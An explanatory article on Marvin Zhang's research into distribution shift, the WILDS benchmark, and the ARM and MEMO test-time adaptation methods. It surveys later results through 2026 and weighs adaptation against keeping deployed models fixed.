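# Marvin Zhang's research on test-time adaptation and what it implies for safe machine learning deployment

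## Marvin Zhang, distribution shift and the WILDS benchmark

Marvin Zhang is a computer scientist who completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021 under Sergey Levine, a researcher in robotics and machine learning. Zhang's thesis is about distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it handles in use. For example, a tumour detector may be trained on slides from three hospitals and then used in a fourth, where the laboratory stains tissue a little differently. Zhang helped to measure how much such changes reduce accuracy, and developed methods that let a model adapt to new data after release.

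dblp's *Marvin Zhang* page, part of an online bibliography of computer science, lists papers from 2015 to 2022. Many of the early ones are about robots. In one project Zhang and colleagues trained a controller in simulation for a robot made of rods and cables, and the controller then had to work on the real machine. They got it across by relying on only the most trustworthy sensors, limiting the robot to safe commands and adding noise to the simulation. Zhang (2021), in *Adaptation Based Approaches to Distribution Shift Problems*, draws a lesson from such cases: where people know a problem well, their own tricks are often the best answer to shift. The thesis then turns to problems where tricks of that kind have worked less well and do not carry over from one case to the next, so that a general method would be worth having.

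Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa led WILDS, a benchmark for measuring how much distribution shift harms a model's performance, and Zhang is one of its 23 authors. Zhang is the first author of the papers on two methods for adapting a model after deployment, adaptive risk minimization (ARM) and marginal entropy minimization with one test point (MEMO). Zhang shares the lead on ARM with Henrik Marklund and Nikita Dhawan, according to the publication list on Marklund's web page, *Henrik Marklund*.

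None of these papers is about the risks of advanced AI, and Zhang has made no known public statement on that subject. Any lesson for AI safety is therefore an inference from the research, and Zhang may not agree with it. In the introduction to the thesis, Zhang does mention safety in a narrower sense, writing that some shifts threaten "performance, fairness, and safety". Zhang's example is driving models that do poorly on night scenes, on traffic signs in bad weather and on pedestrians with darker skin. Zhang also acknowledges there that many shifts are benign and leave overall accuracy intact.

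### New domains and changed proportions

Developers train most models by empirical risk minimization (ERM). They collect n examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, and adjust the model f until its average loss on them, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), is as low as possible. Zhang (2020) explains in *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* that ERM methods assume that the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Under that assumption, a low average error on a large sample is good evidence of a low average error later. If the distribution changes, that evidence is no longer reliable, and a fixed model, whose parameters and internal statistics stay the same after release, has only the robustness it happened to acquire in training.

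*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) describes how data change in terms of domains. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one user. The training data are a mixture of domains, P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₖPₖ, where Pᵢ is the distribution of domain i and the weight qᵢ is its share of the mixture. A shift is a change in the weights.

In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from training, as when images come from a new hospital or camera. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training but the proportions differ, as when a group that wrote few of the training comments writes many of the later ones. Koh and colleagues typically use average error for new domains and worst-case accuracy, meaning accuracy on the domain where the model does worst, for changed proportions. Worst-case accuracy is a sensible choice when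 nobody knows the future proportions, because accuracy on any mixture of domains is a weighted average of the accuracies on each and so cannot fall below the lowest of them.

The remedies ought to differ as well. A developer who worries about an under-represented group has at least some examples of it and can give them more weight. But if all the slides come from three hospitals, reweighting them can't supply examples from a fourth.

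### The design of WILDS

Many benchmarks for distribution shift before WILDS relied on artificial changes, such as recolouring handwritten digits, adding noise to photographs, or training a model on cartoons and testing it on photos. Robustness to such changes may not carry over to those that happen in deployment. Koh and colleagues therefore worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten datasets with natural shifts. Each dataset had to show a substantial drop in performance, reflect a real use, and include several training domains with labels, so that a method could learn robustness from them.

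The hospital dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, holds 455,954 small image patches from lymph-node slides, and the model must decide whether each patch contains tumour. Three of the five hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the tuning data and the fifth the final test data. The wildlife dataset, iWildCam, holds 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, which differ in lighting, angle, background, vegetation and the animals they photograph. The model must identify which of 182 species appears in photos from cameras outside the training set. Models are scored by macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

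Koh and colleagues trained standard models with ERM on all ten datasets and obtained the scores below. For comments and reviews, the "familiar" figure is the average over everyone, and the "unfamiliar" figure is the score for a group or user on which the model performs poorly.

| Task (dataset) | Domains | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species (iWildCam) | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
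| Tumour detection (Camelyon17) | Hospitals | Accuracy, % | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatment of cells (RxRx1) | Experimental batches | Accuracy, % | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Properties of molecules (OGB-MolPCBA) | Molecular scaffolds | Average precision, % | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Wheat heads in photos (GlobalWheat) | Places and times | Accuracy, % | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy, % | 92.2 | 56.0 |
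| Land use from satellites (FMoW) | Years and regions | Worst-region accuracy, % | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth from satellites (PovertyMap) | Countries, urban or rural | Lower of two correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Star ratings (Amazon) | Reviewers | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of users, % | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Code completion (Py150) | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names, % | 75.4 | 67.9 |

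A model may score worse on new domains partly because they are harder, and not only because of the shift. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some countries, and dense wheat is harder for any model to count, wherever it was trained. For the wheat, cell, land-use and poverty data, Koh and colleagues addressed this by training a second model with some data from the test domains mixed in, then scoring both models on the test domains. Any gap between the two cannot come from the test domains being hard, because both models are tested on them. For the hospitals and cameras, they compared familiar domains with unfamiliar ones directly. That is reasonable for the cameras, since there are hundreds of them and they were divided randomly. With only five hospitals, the test hospital could have had more difficult slides, and only later results made that look unlikely.

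Koh and colleagues also picked datasets with large performance drops. They left out others, such as object recognition for driving across locations and Yelp review ratings across users, because standard models lost little performance there. The ten gaps therefore show that shift can harm performance on realistic data, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Training for robustness in advance

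ERM makes no use of the domain labels. A developer who expects a shift can try to exploit them during training and still release a fixed model, and Koh and colleagues tested three methods of this kind:

- CORAL penalises a network when the means and covariances of its last-layer features differ from one domain to another.
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains.
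- Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO, which the tables in Zhang's thesis call DRNN) minimises the loss on the training domain where the loss is highest.

The results were poor. On the unfamiliar hospital, ERM scored 70.3%, group DRO 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%, but repeat runs of each method varied by six to eight points, so the ranking is uncertain. On the unfamiliar cameras, CORAL scored slightly higher than ERM (32.8 against 31.0), and IRM scored only 15.1. ERM had the best score on seven more datasets, sometimes by less than the variation between runs.

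CivilComments was the exception, with group DRO raising worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM reached about 66%, but Koh and colleagues attributed that gain to their code, which showed the model more examples from the minority domain, rather than to the methods. Even 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2% over all comments. It makes sense that the one clear success came on a pure subpopulation shift, because the neglected group was already in the training data and needed only more weight.

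The test was arguably unfair to the methods. Group DRO was designed for subpopulation shift, and CORAL for settings where the developer already has unlabelled data from the new domain. Koh and colleagues make this point themselves and see it as a reason for optimism. A later version of the benchmark, available on the WILDS project site, partly addresses the objection by adding unlabelled data for eight of the ten datasets. It keeps the labelled data and metrics unchanged so that old and new scores remain comparable.

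### Where results stand in 2026

These scores are out of date, but the problem they showed persists in models built the same way. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, a 2026 statistics paper, includes a rerun of the original hospital baseline, a DenseNet-121 network that starts from random parameters. The network reaches 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the two other hospitals.

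The larger change since 2021 is that developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has already trained on a huge collection of images, and add a small classifier on top. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) froze Phikon, a foundation model trained on about 40 million tissue images, and fitted classifiers to its output using data from the three training hospitals. Their best classifier, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that judges a new case by its similarity to known ones), scored 97.3% on the fifth hospital, compared with 54.8% for a vision transformer trained from scratch. The 97.3% is not a standard leaderboard entry because Phikon brings in outside data, but it adds to the evidence that the fifth hospital's slides are not especially hard, and so that the 2021 gap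 was mostly due to distribution shift.

Pretraining alone did not produce that score, however. A plain neural network on the same Phikon features managed only 81.1%, about the same as a network that Zheng and colleagues trained directly on the pixels. The reason is instructive. The plain network ranked patches well: given one tumour patch and one normal patch, it assigned the tumour patch the higher score about 96% of the time. Yet it missed 38% of tumours, because at the new hospital many of their scores fell below the cut-off of 0.5. Much of the loss therefore lay in calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Gaussian process kept its calibration and missed 3%. (The neural networks had one run each, the Gaussian process five.)

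The foundation model's training data also matters. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports results on a held-out Camelyon17 hospital for models that link images to text, with no further training on the task. BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model, got 62.1% right and OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP got 42.6%, where guessing would get about 50%. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark that covers all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals, likewise ranks specialised pathology models such as Virchow2 and UNI above CLIP on a reliability index.

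Even the specialised models' features retain information about the hospital. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an index of whether the patches that a model treats as most similar share a diagnosis across hospitals. On Camelyon data, the index ranged from 0.019 for Phikon-v2 to 0.836 for the paper's own model, HERO, and three of the seven models scored below 0.5. A classifier built on such features can rely on the hospital instead of the disease, so an excellent result at one new hospital is weak evidence about the next. Broader comparisons help, and some now include Camelyon17-WILDS. *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of 16 datasets for comparing 23 foundation models.

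Progress on the wildlife cameras is harder to interpret. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a page of published scores, lists a macro F1 of 46 on unfamiliar cameras for a large CLIP model from December 2022, up from the original baseline's 31.0. That is close to the baseline's 47.0 on familiar cameras, but a stronger model probably does better on familiar cameras too, so the gap between the two may not have closed.

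The CLIP model had been fine-tuned, meaning it was trained further on the task. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, note that fine-tuning improves CLIP on familiar data but often makes it worse under shift. They found that the similarity between the model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning was 0.40, where 1 means identical, and that only 19% of the original features survived. Averaging the old and new parameters raised the similarity to 0.83. For wildlife, *WildIng* (2026) describes existing models that rely on images alone as highly sensitive to a change of region. It adds written descriptions to the images because the words for an animal stay the same when the scenery changes.

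## The case for adapting at test time: ARM and MEMO

### When no fixed rule can be right

Some people write a "2" with a loop at the bottom, which can make it look exactly like another person's "a". A model that reads one character at a time must give that shape a single answer, so it will misread one of the two writers. Zhang uses this example to argue for adaptation. A new user of a handwriting app writes whole sentences, so a model can use the other characters to interpret the ambiguous one without the user labeling anything. If this user's clear "2"s have no loops, the ambiguous shape is probably an "a".

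Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with points on a plane from two groups, where some identical points have different labels depending on the group. Any model with a single decision boundary misclassifies at least half of those ambiguous points, and robust training can only change which group's points are misclassified. The paper also tests a real example, an ambiguous handwritten character. A model trained with ARM misclassified it as "2" when given two unlabelled characters from the same writer, but correctly classified it as "a" when given 50.

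This works only if the unlabelled characters carry information about the labels. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition under which they carry enough. The condition is that a domain's input distribution, p(x), determines its labelling rule, p(y|x), which is the probability of each answer y given an input x. That is, p(y|x) = M(p(x)) for some function M that is the same for all domains. The predictor f(x, p(x)) with the lowest average loss over the whole population of domains then does as well, in almost every domain, as the best predictor anyone could build with that domain's own labels.

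The proof starts from the fact that no predictor can beat the best classifier for a given domain. A predictor that has p(x) can match that classifier in every domain, because it can use M to derive the labelling rule and then apply the best classifier for that rule. A predictor that minimises the average loss must therefore match the best classifier in almost every domain.

Blanchard and colleagues had a medical case in mind. A flow cytometer measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample, and a pathologist must then separate one type of cell, such as lymphocytes, from the rest. The measurements vary from patient to patient, so no single boundary works for everyone. Experts still draw the boundary for a new patient by looking at scatter plots of unlabelled cells. Their success suggests that the condition roughly holds in this case.

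ARM fails if two domains have identical inputs but swapped labels. Suppose two clinics produce statistically identical slides, but one records tumours as 1 and the other records them as 0. No number of unlabelled slides can reveal which clinic they came from. Zhang places such problems outside the scope of ARM. Less extreme versions occur in practice. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) call it concept shift when the inputs stay the same but the labels change, and they give a change in how people annotate the data as one example.

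Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* that a batch can help only if it adds information about the domain beyond what the single input contains, and only if the right label for an input depends on the domain. If the edge of a brain scan already reveals the scanner's brand, other scans from the same machine add nothing. In theory, a batch also doesn't help under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right label for each input does not.

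Yet most test-time adaptation methods target covariate shift, according to Xiao and Snoek. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about ideal predictors. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a good fixed rule exists, but a network trained on sharp photos may not have learned it. Adaptation can then make up for incomplete learning. This argument is weaker than the one from ambiguity, because better training could in principle solve the same problem.

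### How ARM trains a model to adapt

A developer could train a model in the ordinary way and bolt on an adaptation procedure afterwards. ARM instead rehearses the adaptation during training. The model has two parts: a predictor g with parameters θ, and an adaptation procedure h with parameters φ. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick one training domain at random, such as one writer.
2. Draw K examples from it.
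3. Adapt the predictor using the inputs alone, which gives new parameters θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K; φ).
4. Predict the answers for the same K inputs with the adapted predictor, and use the labels to compute the loss.
5. Adjust θ and φ to make that loss smaller.

ARM trains θ and φ to minimise the average, over training domains and batches, of (1/K) Σ loss(g(xₖ; θ′), yₖ). Unlike ERM, ARM measures the loss after the model has adapted. Step 3 uses no labels, so the model can repeat it unchanged on a new user's data. It does need a batch from a single domain, though Zhang also tests a version that updates as inputs arrive one by one. On one image benchmark, that version came close to full accuracy within 50 inputs.

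Zhang describes three ways to build h. One of them, ARM-CML, adds a second network that turns each input into a vector and averages the vectors over the batch. The predictor receives this average, called the context, alongside each input. The weights stay the same after release and only the context changes.

ARM-BN builds on batch normalization (BN), a standard component that rescales a network's internal signals by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. A fixed model uses averages and spreads stored during training, while BN adaptation computes them from the test batch. If a hospital's darker stain raises some internal signal on every slide, subtracting the new average removes the change. ARM-BN also uses test-batch statistics after release, but each of its training batches comes from a single domain, so the network learns to use the kind of statistics it will receive after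 release.

In ARM-LL, a small extra network assigns a penalty to the predictor's outputs on the unlabelled batch, and the predictor takes one gradient step to reduce it. Training shapes the penalty so that this step also reduces the real error.

### How much ARM gained

Zhang tested the methods on four image problems where adaptation had a good chance of helping. FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, with 262 writers for training and 35 others for testing. In the rotated digits data, some angles have only 108 of the 32,292 training images each. CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C consist of small photos with artificial noise, blur or weather, and most of the test corruptions are types that don't appear in training. The table gives worst-case accuracy in percent. Test-time training, a rival method, trains the model to detect how far an image is rotated and continues that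 training on the test inputs.

| Method | Handwriting | Rotated digits | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, fixed | 62.4 | 74.5 | 54.1 | 20.3 |
| BN adaptation | 65.7 | 78.0 | 60.6 | 26.5 |
| Test-time training | 68.6 | 81.1 | 61.5 | 27.6 |
| ARM-CML | 70.9 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| ARM-CML, trained on mixed batches | 61.8 | 63.5 | 58.8 | 26.3 |
| ARM-BN | 64.5 | 83.3 | 61.7 | 28.3 |
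| ARM-LL | 67.0 | 88.9 | 61.2 | 25.4 |

The mixed-batch row is the most useful control. It uses the same network as ARM-CML but mixes examples from many domains in each training batch, so the model cannot learn what a single writer's batch looks like. On handwriting, worst-case accuracy falls from 70.9% to 61.8%, which removes the whole gain, as the ambiguity argument predicts.

On the corrupted photos of CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, most of the benefit comes from adapting, and learning to adapt adds about one point. ARM-BN beats ERM by 7.6 points, but plain BN adaptation already provides 6.5 of them. A fixed model can also achieve some of the gain on rotated digits. Training that gives rare angles equal weight reaches 80.3% without adaptation.

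A later rerun casts some doubt on the handwriting result. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) tested ARM with 100 unlabelled characters from each writer. Average accuracy was 84.6%, against 79.3% for ERM, which agrees with Zhang's finding that ARM helps on average. But worst-case accuracy was 58.8%, against 59.0% for ERM, so ARM did not help with the writer who had the worst results. ARM also relies on the batch, and when it had no other characters from the writer, its average accuracy fell to 49.5%, far below ERM's.

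### MEMO: adapting to a single input

ARM needs labelled domains, a batch of test inputs and control over training. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) needs none of these, because it takes a model that someone else has already trained and adapts it to one image at a time.

The method makes B altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it slightly or changing its colours. The model predicts class probabilities for each copy, and MEMO averages them into a single distribution p̄. It then computes the entropy of that average, H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y), which is low when the average puts most of its probability on one class. One gradient step on all the model's parameters reduces this entropy. The adapted model classifies the original image, and MEMO restores the old parameters before the next one. (When Zhang and colleagues let the changes accumulate instead, the model tended to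 collapse into giving one confident answer to everything.)

The entropy of the average prediction is different from the average of the entropies. Suppose there are two classes and two copies, and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one copy and (0.1, 0.9) for the other. Each prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.33, so the mean entropy is also 0.33. But the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two classes. If the model predicted (0.9, 0.1) for both copies, the entropy of the average would be 0.33. MEMO therefore penalises disagreement between copies as well as lack of confidence. The predictions should agree because a small rotation doesn't change what a photo shows.

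The penalty contains no information about which copy is right. If the average is exactly tied, the gradient is zero and the step changes nothing. If one class has a slightly higher average probability, say (0.51, 0.49), the step pushes both copies towards that class. MEMO therefore strengthens the class that already leads in the average, which helps when that class is a better answer than the model's prediction on the original image.

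Zhang and colleagues tested MEMO on three variants of ImageNet, a large photo collection. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photos that classifiers find hard. The figures below are error percentages, except on ImageNet-C, which has its own error score averaged over types of corruption. Lower is better for all of them. "Averaging" means answering with the average prediction over the altered copies, with no gradient step. "One-image BN" shifts the stored BN statistics a little towards those of the test image.

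| Model | Test set | Unadapted | Averaging | One-image BN | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 76.7 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| RVT*-small | ImageNet-C | 49.4 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| RVT*-small | ImageNet-R | 52.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 43.8 |
| RVT*-small | ImageNet-A | 73.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram | ImageNet-A | 54.9 | 49.1 | 58.9 | 43.2 |

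MEMO improves on the unadapted model in every row, but the gradient step accounts for only part of the gain. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, MEMO includes one-image BN by default, and on ImageNet-C that component alone accounts for 5.3 of the 6.8 points. The gradient step matters more for RVT*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness, and for the large ResNeXt, pretrained on billions of Instagram images. MEMO lowers the ResNeXt's error by 11.7 points, while averaging alone lowers it by 5.8. This is the paper's best evidence that adaptation can still help a model with very broad training.

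The penalty on disagreement matters less than the worked example might suggest. When Zhang and colleagues instead minimised the mean entropy of the model's predictions on the copies, RVT*-small scored 41.2 on ImageNet-C, against 40.6 with MEMO (lower is better). On ImageNet-A the simpler objective was ahead by 0.1 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model more confident on altered copies, whether or not its predictions agree.

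Methods with access to many test images can do much better than MEMO on corruptions. BN adaptation on batches of 256 images reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score to 61.6, compared with MEMO's 69.9. A batch of images with the same corruption contains much more information about it than a single image does. On ImageNet-A, where the images have no common defect, larger batches barely helped ResNet-50 and made RVT*-small worse. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) later reported another useful but limited gain from MEMO, which raised ResNet-50's average accuracy over 15 types of corruption from 18.0% to 23.9%.

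MEMO is slow. With 64 copies it took 0.97 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 0.025 seconds for one-image BN. Most of that time went to making the copies, which the code did one after another, so a better implementation could be much faster. Using four copies cut the time to 0.10 seconds and kept much of the accuracy gain.

### Zhang's forecast and later work

Zhang ends the thesis by arguing that deep networks can usually absorb more information even after training on large datasets, and that techniques which provide it at test time will probably "beat out" methods with a static model. Zhang adds that no single approach is likely to suit every shift. Test-time adaptation has attracted many researchers, and Xiao and Snoek's survey covers more than 400 papers.

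ARM's closest successor, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), borrows an idea from language models, which can pick up a task from the text in their prompt without any change to their weights. Gupta and colleagues train a transformer on sequences of unlabelled inputs from one domain, and it predicts each input's label using all the earlier inputs as context. ARM-CML compresses a batch into one average, which can obscure a single informative example, whereas the transformer can attend to individual inputs.

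On handwriting, ICRM's average accuracy was 78.7% with no context and 87.8% with 100 characters of context. When the training sequences mixed several writers, accuracy with 100 characters fell to 80.9%. These results again support the ambiguity argument, with a different architecture. ICRM also raised worst-case accuracy to 70.6%, while ARM did not improve it in the same tests.

The tumour data from WILDS show that a high score after adaptation can be due to training instead. ICRM reached 90.8% on the unfamiliar hospital with 100 context images, compared with 68.6% for ERM, but it scored 92.0% with no context at all. The improvement came from the way the model was trained, and a hospital could have had it without adaptation. The architecture alone does not explain it either, since an ERM model with the same transformer scored 50.1%.

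Müller and colleagues use the context for another purpose, to detect unfamiliar domains. Their model also summarises a batch of unlabelled inputs, and they measure how far that summary lies from those of training batches. A large distance suggests a new kind of domain, where adaptation may involve risky extrapolation, so the system can switch to a model chosen for robustness. This check can work even when each input looks normal by itself.

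MEMO's main successors use CLIP, which classifies a photo by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) use MEMO's objective to adjust only the numbers that represent the words "a photo of a", leaving the network unchanged to avoid damaging what it has learned. They also discard the altered copies of the photo, or views, on which CLIP is least confident, because a random crop may have cut out the object. Their method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.6 points on average under natural shifts and by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A.

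Others have varied which parameters the gradient step updates. Imam, Gani and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization*, adjust a small set of weights inside the network and report better results than prompt tuning. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), a survey, describes another variant that recognises activities in video. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) warns that minimising entropy over altered views can make a model confident in wrong answers, and proposes a replacement objective.

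The hardest test of this line of work came in November 2026, when Sukumar and Thayasiyam's *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* varied one stage of the TPT procedure at a time on ImageNet-A. Choosing which augmented copies of an image to keep contributed 18.94 percentage points of accuracy, and averaging them contributed 2.13. The gradient step contributed −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper also reports that MEMO's gradient step improved the averaged prediction in none of 54 configurations. That doesn't contradict the ResNeXt result, because Zhang and colleagues scored the adapted model on the original image, not on the average over augmented copies.

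Their mathematics helps explain the finding. For any pair of classes, the direction of the push depends only on which class has the higher average probability, as in the two-class example above. Views on which the model is nearly certain contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and TPT keeps only the most certain views. With more than two classes, a step can lower the entropy of the average while moving one view's prediction further from that average, so the objective does not guarantee that the views will agree.

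Confidence is also a poor guide for choosing views. Sukumar and Thayasiyam looked at images where the average over views was wrong but at least one view gave the right class. On those images, entropy ranked a correct view above an incorrect one about 50% of the time, which is chance level. Considering how much of the original image each crop covers, which is already known, improved accuracy over entropy alone on 14 of 15 datasets. Choosing and averaging views leave CLIP's parameters unchanged, so a fixed model could have achieved nearly all of the gain they measured on ImageNet-A.

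## The case for keeping the deployed model fixed

A fixed model may do badly on unfamiliar data, but it always gives the same answer to the same image, so its developers' test results still apply after release. An adapting model changes after those tests. Without labels, adaptation methods cannot directly measure whether a change helped, and many of them optimize for confidence, which can increase without the model becoming more accurate.

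### Mixed results on WILDS

Some of the best evidence for caution comes from Zhang's own results. For the thesis, Zhang tested two adaptive methods on five WILDS image datasets: BN adaptation, which uses statistics from the test batch, and ARM-BN, which also trains the network to work with them. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Task (dataset) | Measure | ERM, fixed | BN adaptation | ARM-BN |
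|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection (Camelyon17) | Accuracy, % | 70.3 | 88.6 | 87.2 |
| Animal species (iWildCam) | Accuracy, % | 71.6 | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Animal species (iWildCam) | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 13.8 | 23.2 |
| Genetic treatment of cells (RxRx1) | Accuracy, % | 29.9 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
| Land use (FMoW) | Worst-region accuracy, % | 32.3 | 30.2 | 24.6 |
| Wealth (PovertyMap) | Lower of two correlations | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

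BN adaptation improved results by 18 points on the hospital data but worsened them by 25 on the camera data. A likely reason is that the batch average captures different information in each case. Slides from one hospital share a stain that is unrelated to whether they contain tumours, so subtracting it does no harm. Photos from one camera share a background but may also share a species, in which case subtracting the average removes some of the evidence needed to identify the animal. In a related finding, Tomar (2025) reports in *Adaptive Test-Time Learning Under Domain Shift* that most adaptation methods fail when conditions change gradually and successive inputs resemble each other. Tomar's remedy includes a correction for the skewed batch statistics.

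ARM-BN recovered most of the lost accuracy on the camera data, but its macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, stayed well below the fixed model's. On land use, it reduced performance more than plain BN adaptation did, and average accuracy also fell, from 53.0% to 42.0%. Its apparent gain on wealth prediction is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 0.21.

Zhang suggests that where adaptation failed, the inputs may contain little information about the labelling rule, or the training domains may be too few or have too little in common. These explanations are reasonable, but a developer could not have used them to predict which datasets would benefit. Finding out requires labelled examples from the new domain, which test-time adaptation is supposed to do without.

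### Confidence without accuracy

Tent, a widely used method from 2020, supplements BN adaptation with gradient steps that lower the entropy of the model's predictions on each test batch. It normally keeps these changes for the next batch. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with MEMO, Tent cut ResNet-50's error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 54.4, a much larger gain than MEMO's. But it raised the error of RVT\*-small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet-A from 73.9% to 82.1%. BN adaptation alone raised that error to 78.3%, so the entropy objective probably caused only part of the increase.

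Lowering entropy raises the probability of whichever class the model already favors, as the two-class example for MEMO showed. Suppose a model's averaged prediction for an image is (0.6, 0.4) and an update moves it to (0.9, 0.1). If the second class is correct, its probability drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

A well-calibrated model would classify about 60 of 100 such images correctly. If the update affects each image the same way, the model gives the same answers and is still right on about 60, but its stated confidence is now 90%. If a pathologist reviews every case where confidence is below 80%, all 100 images would go to the pathologist before the update and none would afterwards.

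Real updates are less simple than the worked example because all images share the model's parameters, so a step on one image changes the predictions for others. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found in *The Entropy Enigma* that this can help. They removed every noisy ImageNet photo that the model classified correctly and ran Tent on the rest. Adapting to these misclassified photos still raised accuracy on separate photos by 10.5%, compared with 12.4% when they removed nothing. Adaptation therefore doesn't depend on the model being right at first, so the worked example can't fully explain it.

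Press and colleagues explain the rise and later fall in accuracy by changes in embeddings, the network's internal representations of images. Early in adaptation, the embeddings of test images form tighter clusters close to those of training images from the same class, and accuracy rises. Later the clusters keep tightening but drift away from the training images, and accuracy falls. The researchers tracked a ResNet-50 through 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images. The clusters became better defined in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. During the decline, accuracy fell most where the clusters had drifted furthest (a correlation of −0.79).

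Tidy clusters and confident predictions can accompany falling accuracy, so anyone who relies on the objective as a sign of progress can be seriously misled. The clustering is only indirect evidence about calibration, because it is not the same as stated confidence. The clearest example of miscalibration came when MEMO kept its changes from one input to the next and the model collapsed into giving the same confident answer every time. On a test with 1,000 equally common classes, such a model would be right on one image in a thousand. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which averaging a fixed model's predictions over altered copies of an input improved both accuracy and calibration.

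### How errors accumulate

A model that carries its changes forward learns from its own predictions. A wrong prediction produces a bad update, the update makes the next predictions worse, and those predictions drive the next update. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, describe this loop for a popular family of methods that keep two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, supplies labels, and the other, the student, learns from them. Each update to the student's parameters has two parts:

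θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + dₙ + εₙ

Here dₙ is the step that the true labels would have produced, and εₙ is the error from the teacher's wrong labels. The teacher is meant to provide stability because its parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's. At each step it typically keeps 99.9% of its old parameters and takes 0.1% from the student. But the original model's direct share of that average after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors. Its labels get worse, so εₙ grows, and the student's larger errors are then averaged into the teacher.

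This may not show up in short tests. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer one, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run. Two corruptions affect every image, and one fades in as the other fades out, as when fog turns to rain. CCC has three levels of difficulty, with the mix of corruptions adjusted so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would score about 34%, 17% or 2% throughout. The table compares accuracy (in percent) on CCC with accuracy on an older test a tenth as long.

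| Method | Older, shorter test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| BN adaptation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA is a teacher-student method that restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at each step. ETA resembles Tent but skips inputs with uncertain or repetitive predictions. EATA is ETA plus a penalty for moving away from the original weights, and RDumb is ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps.

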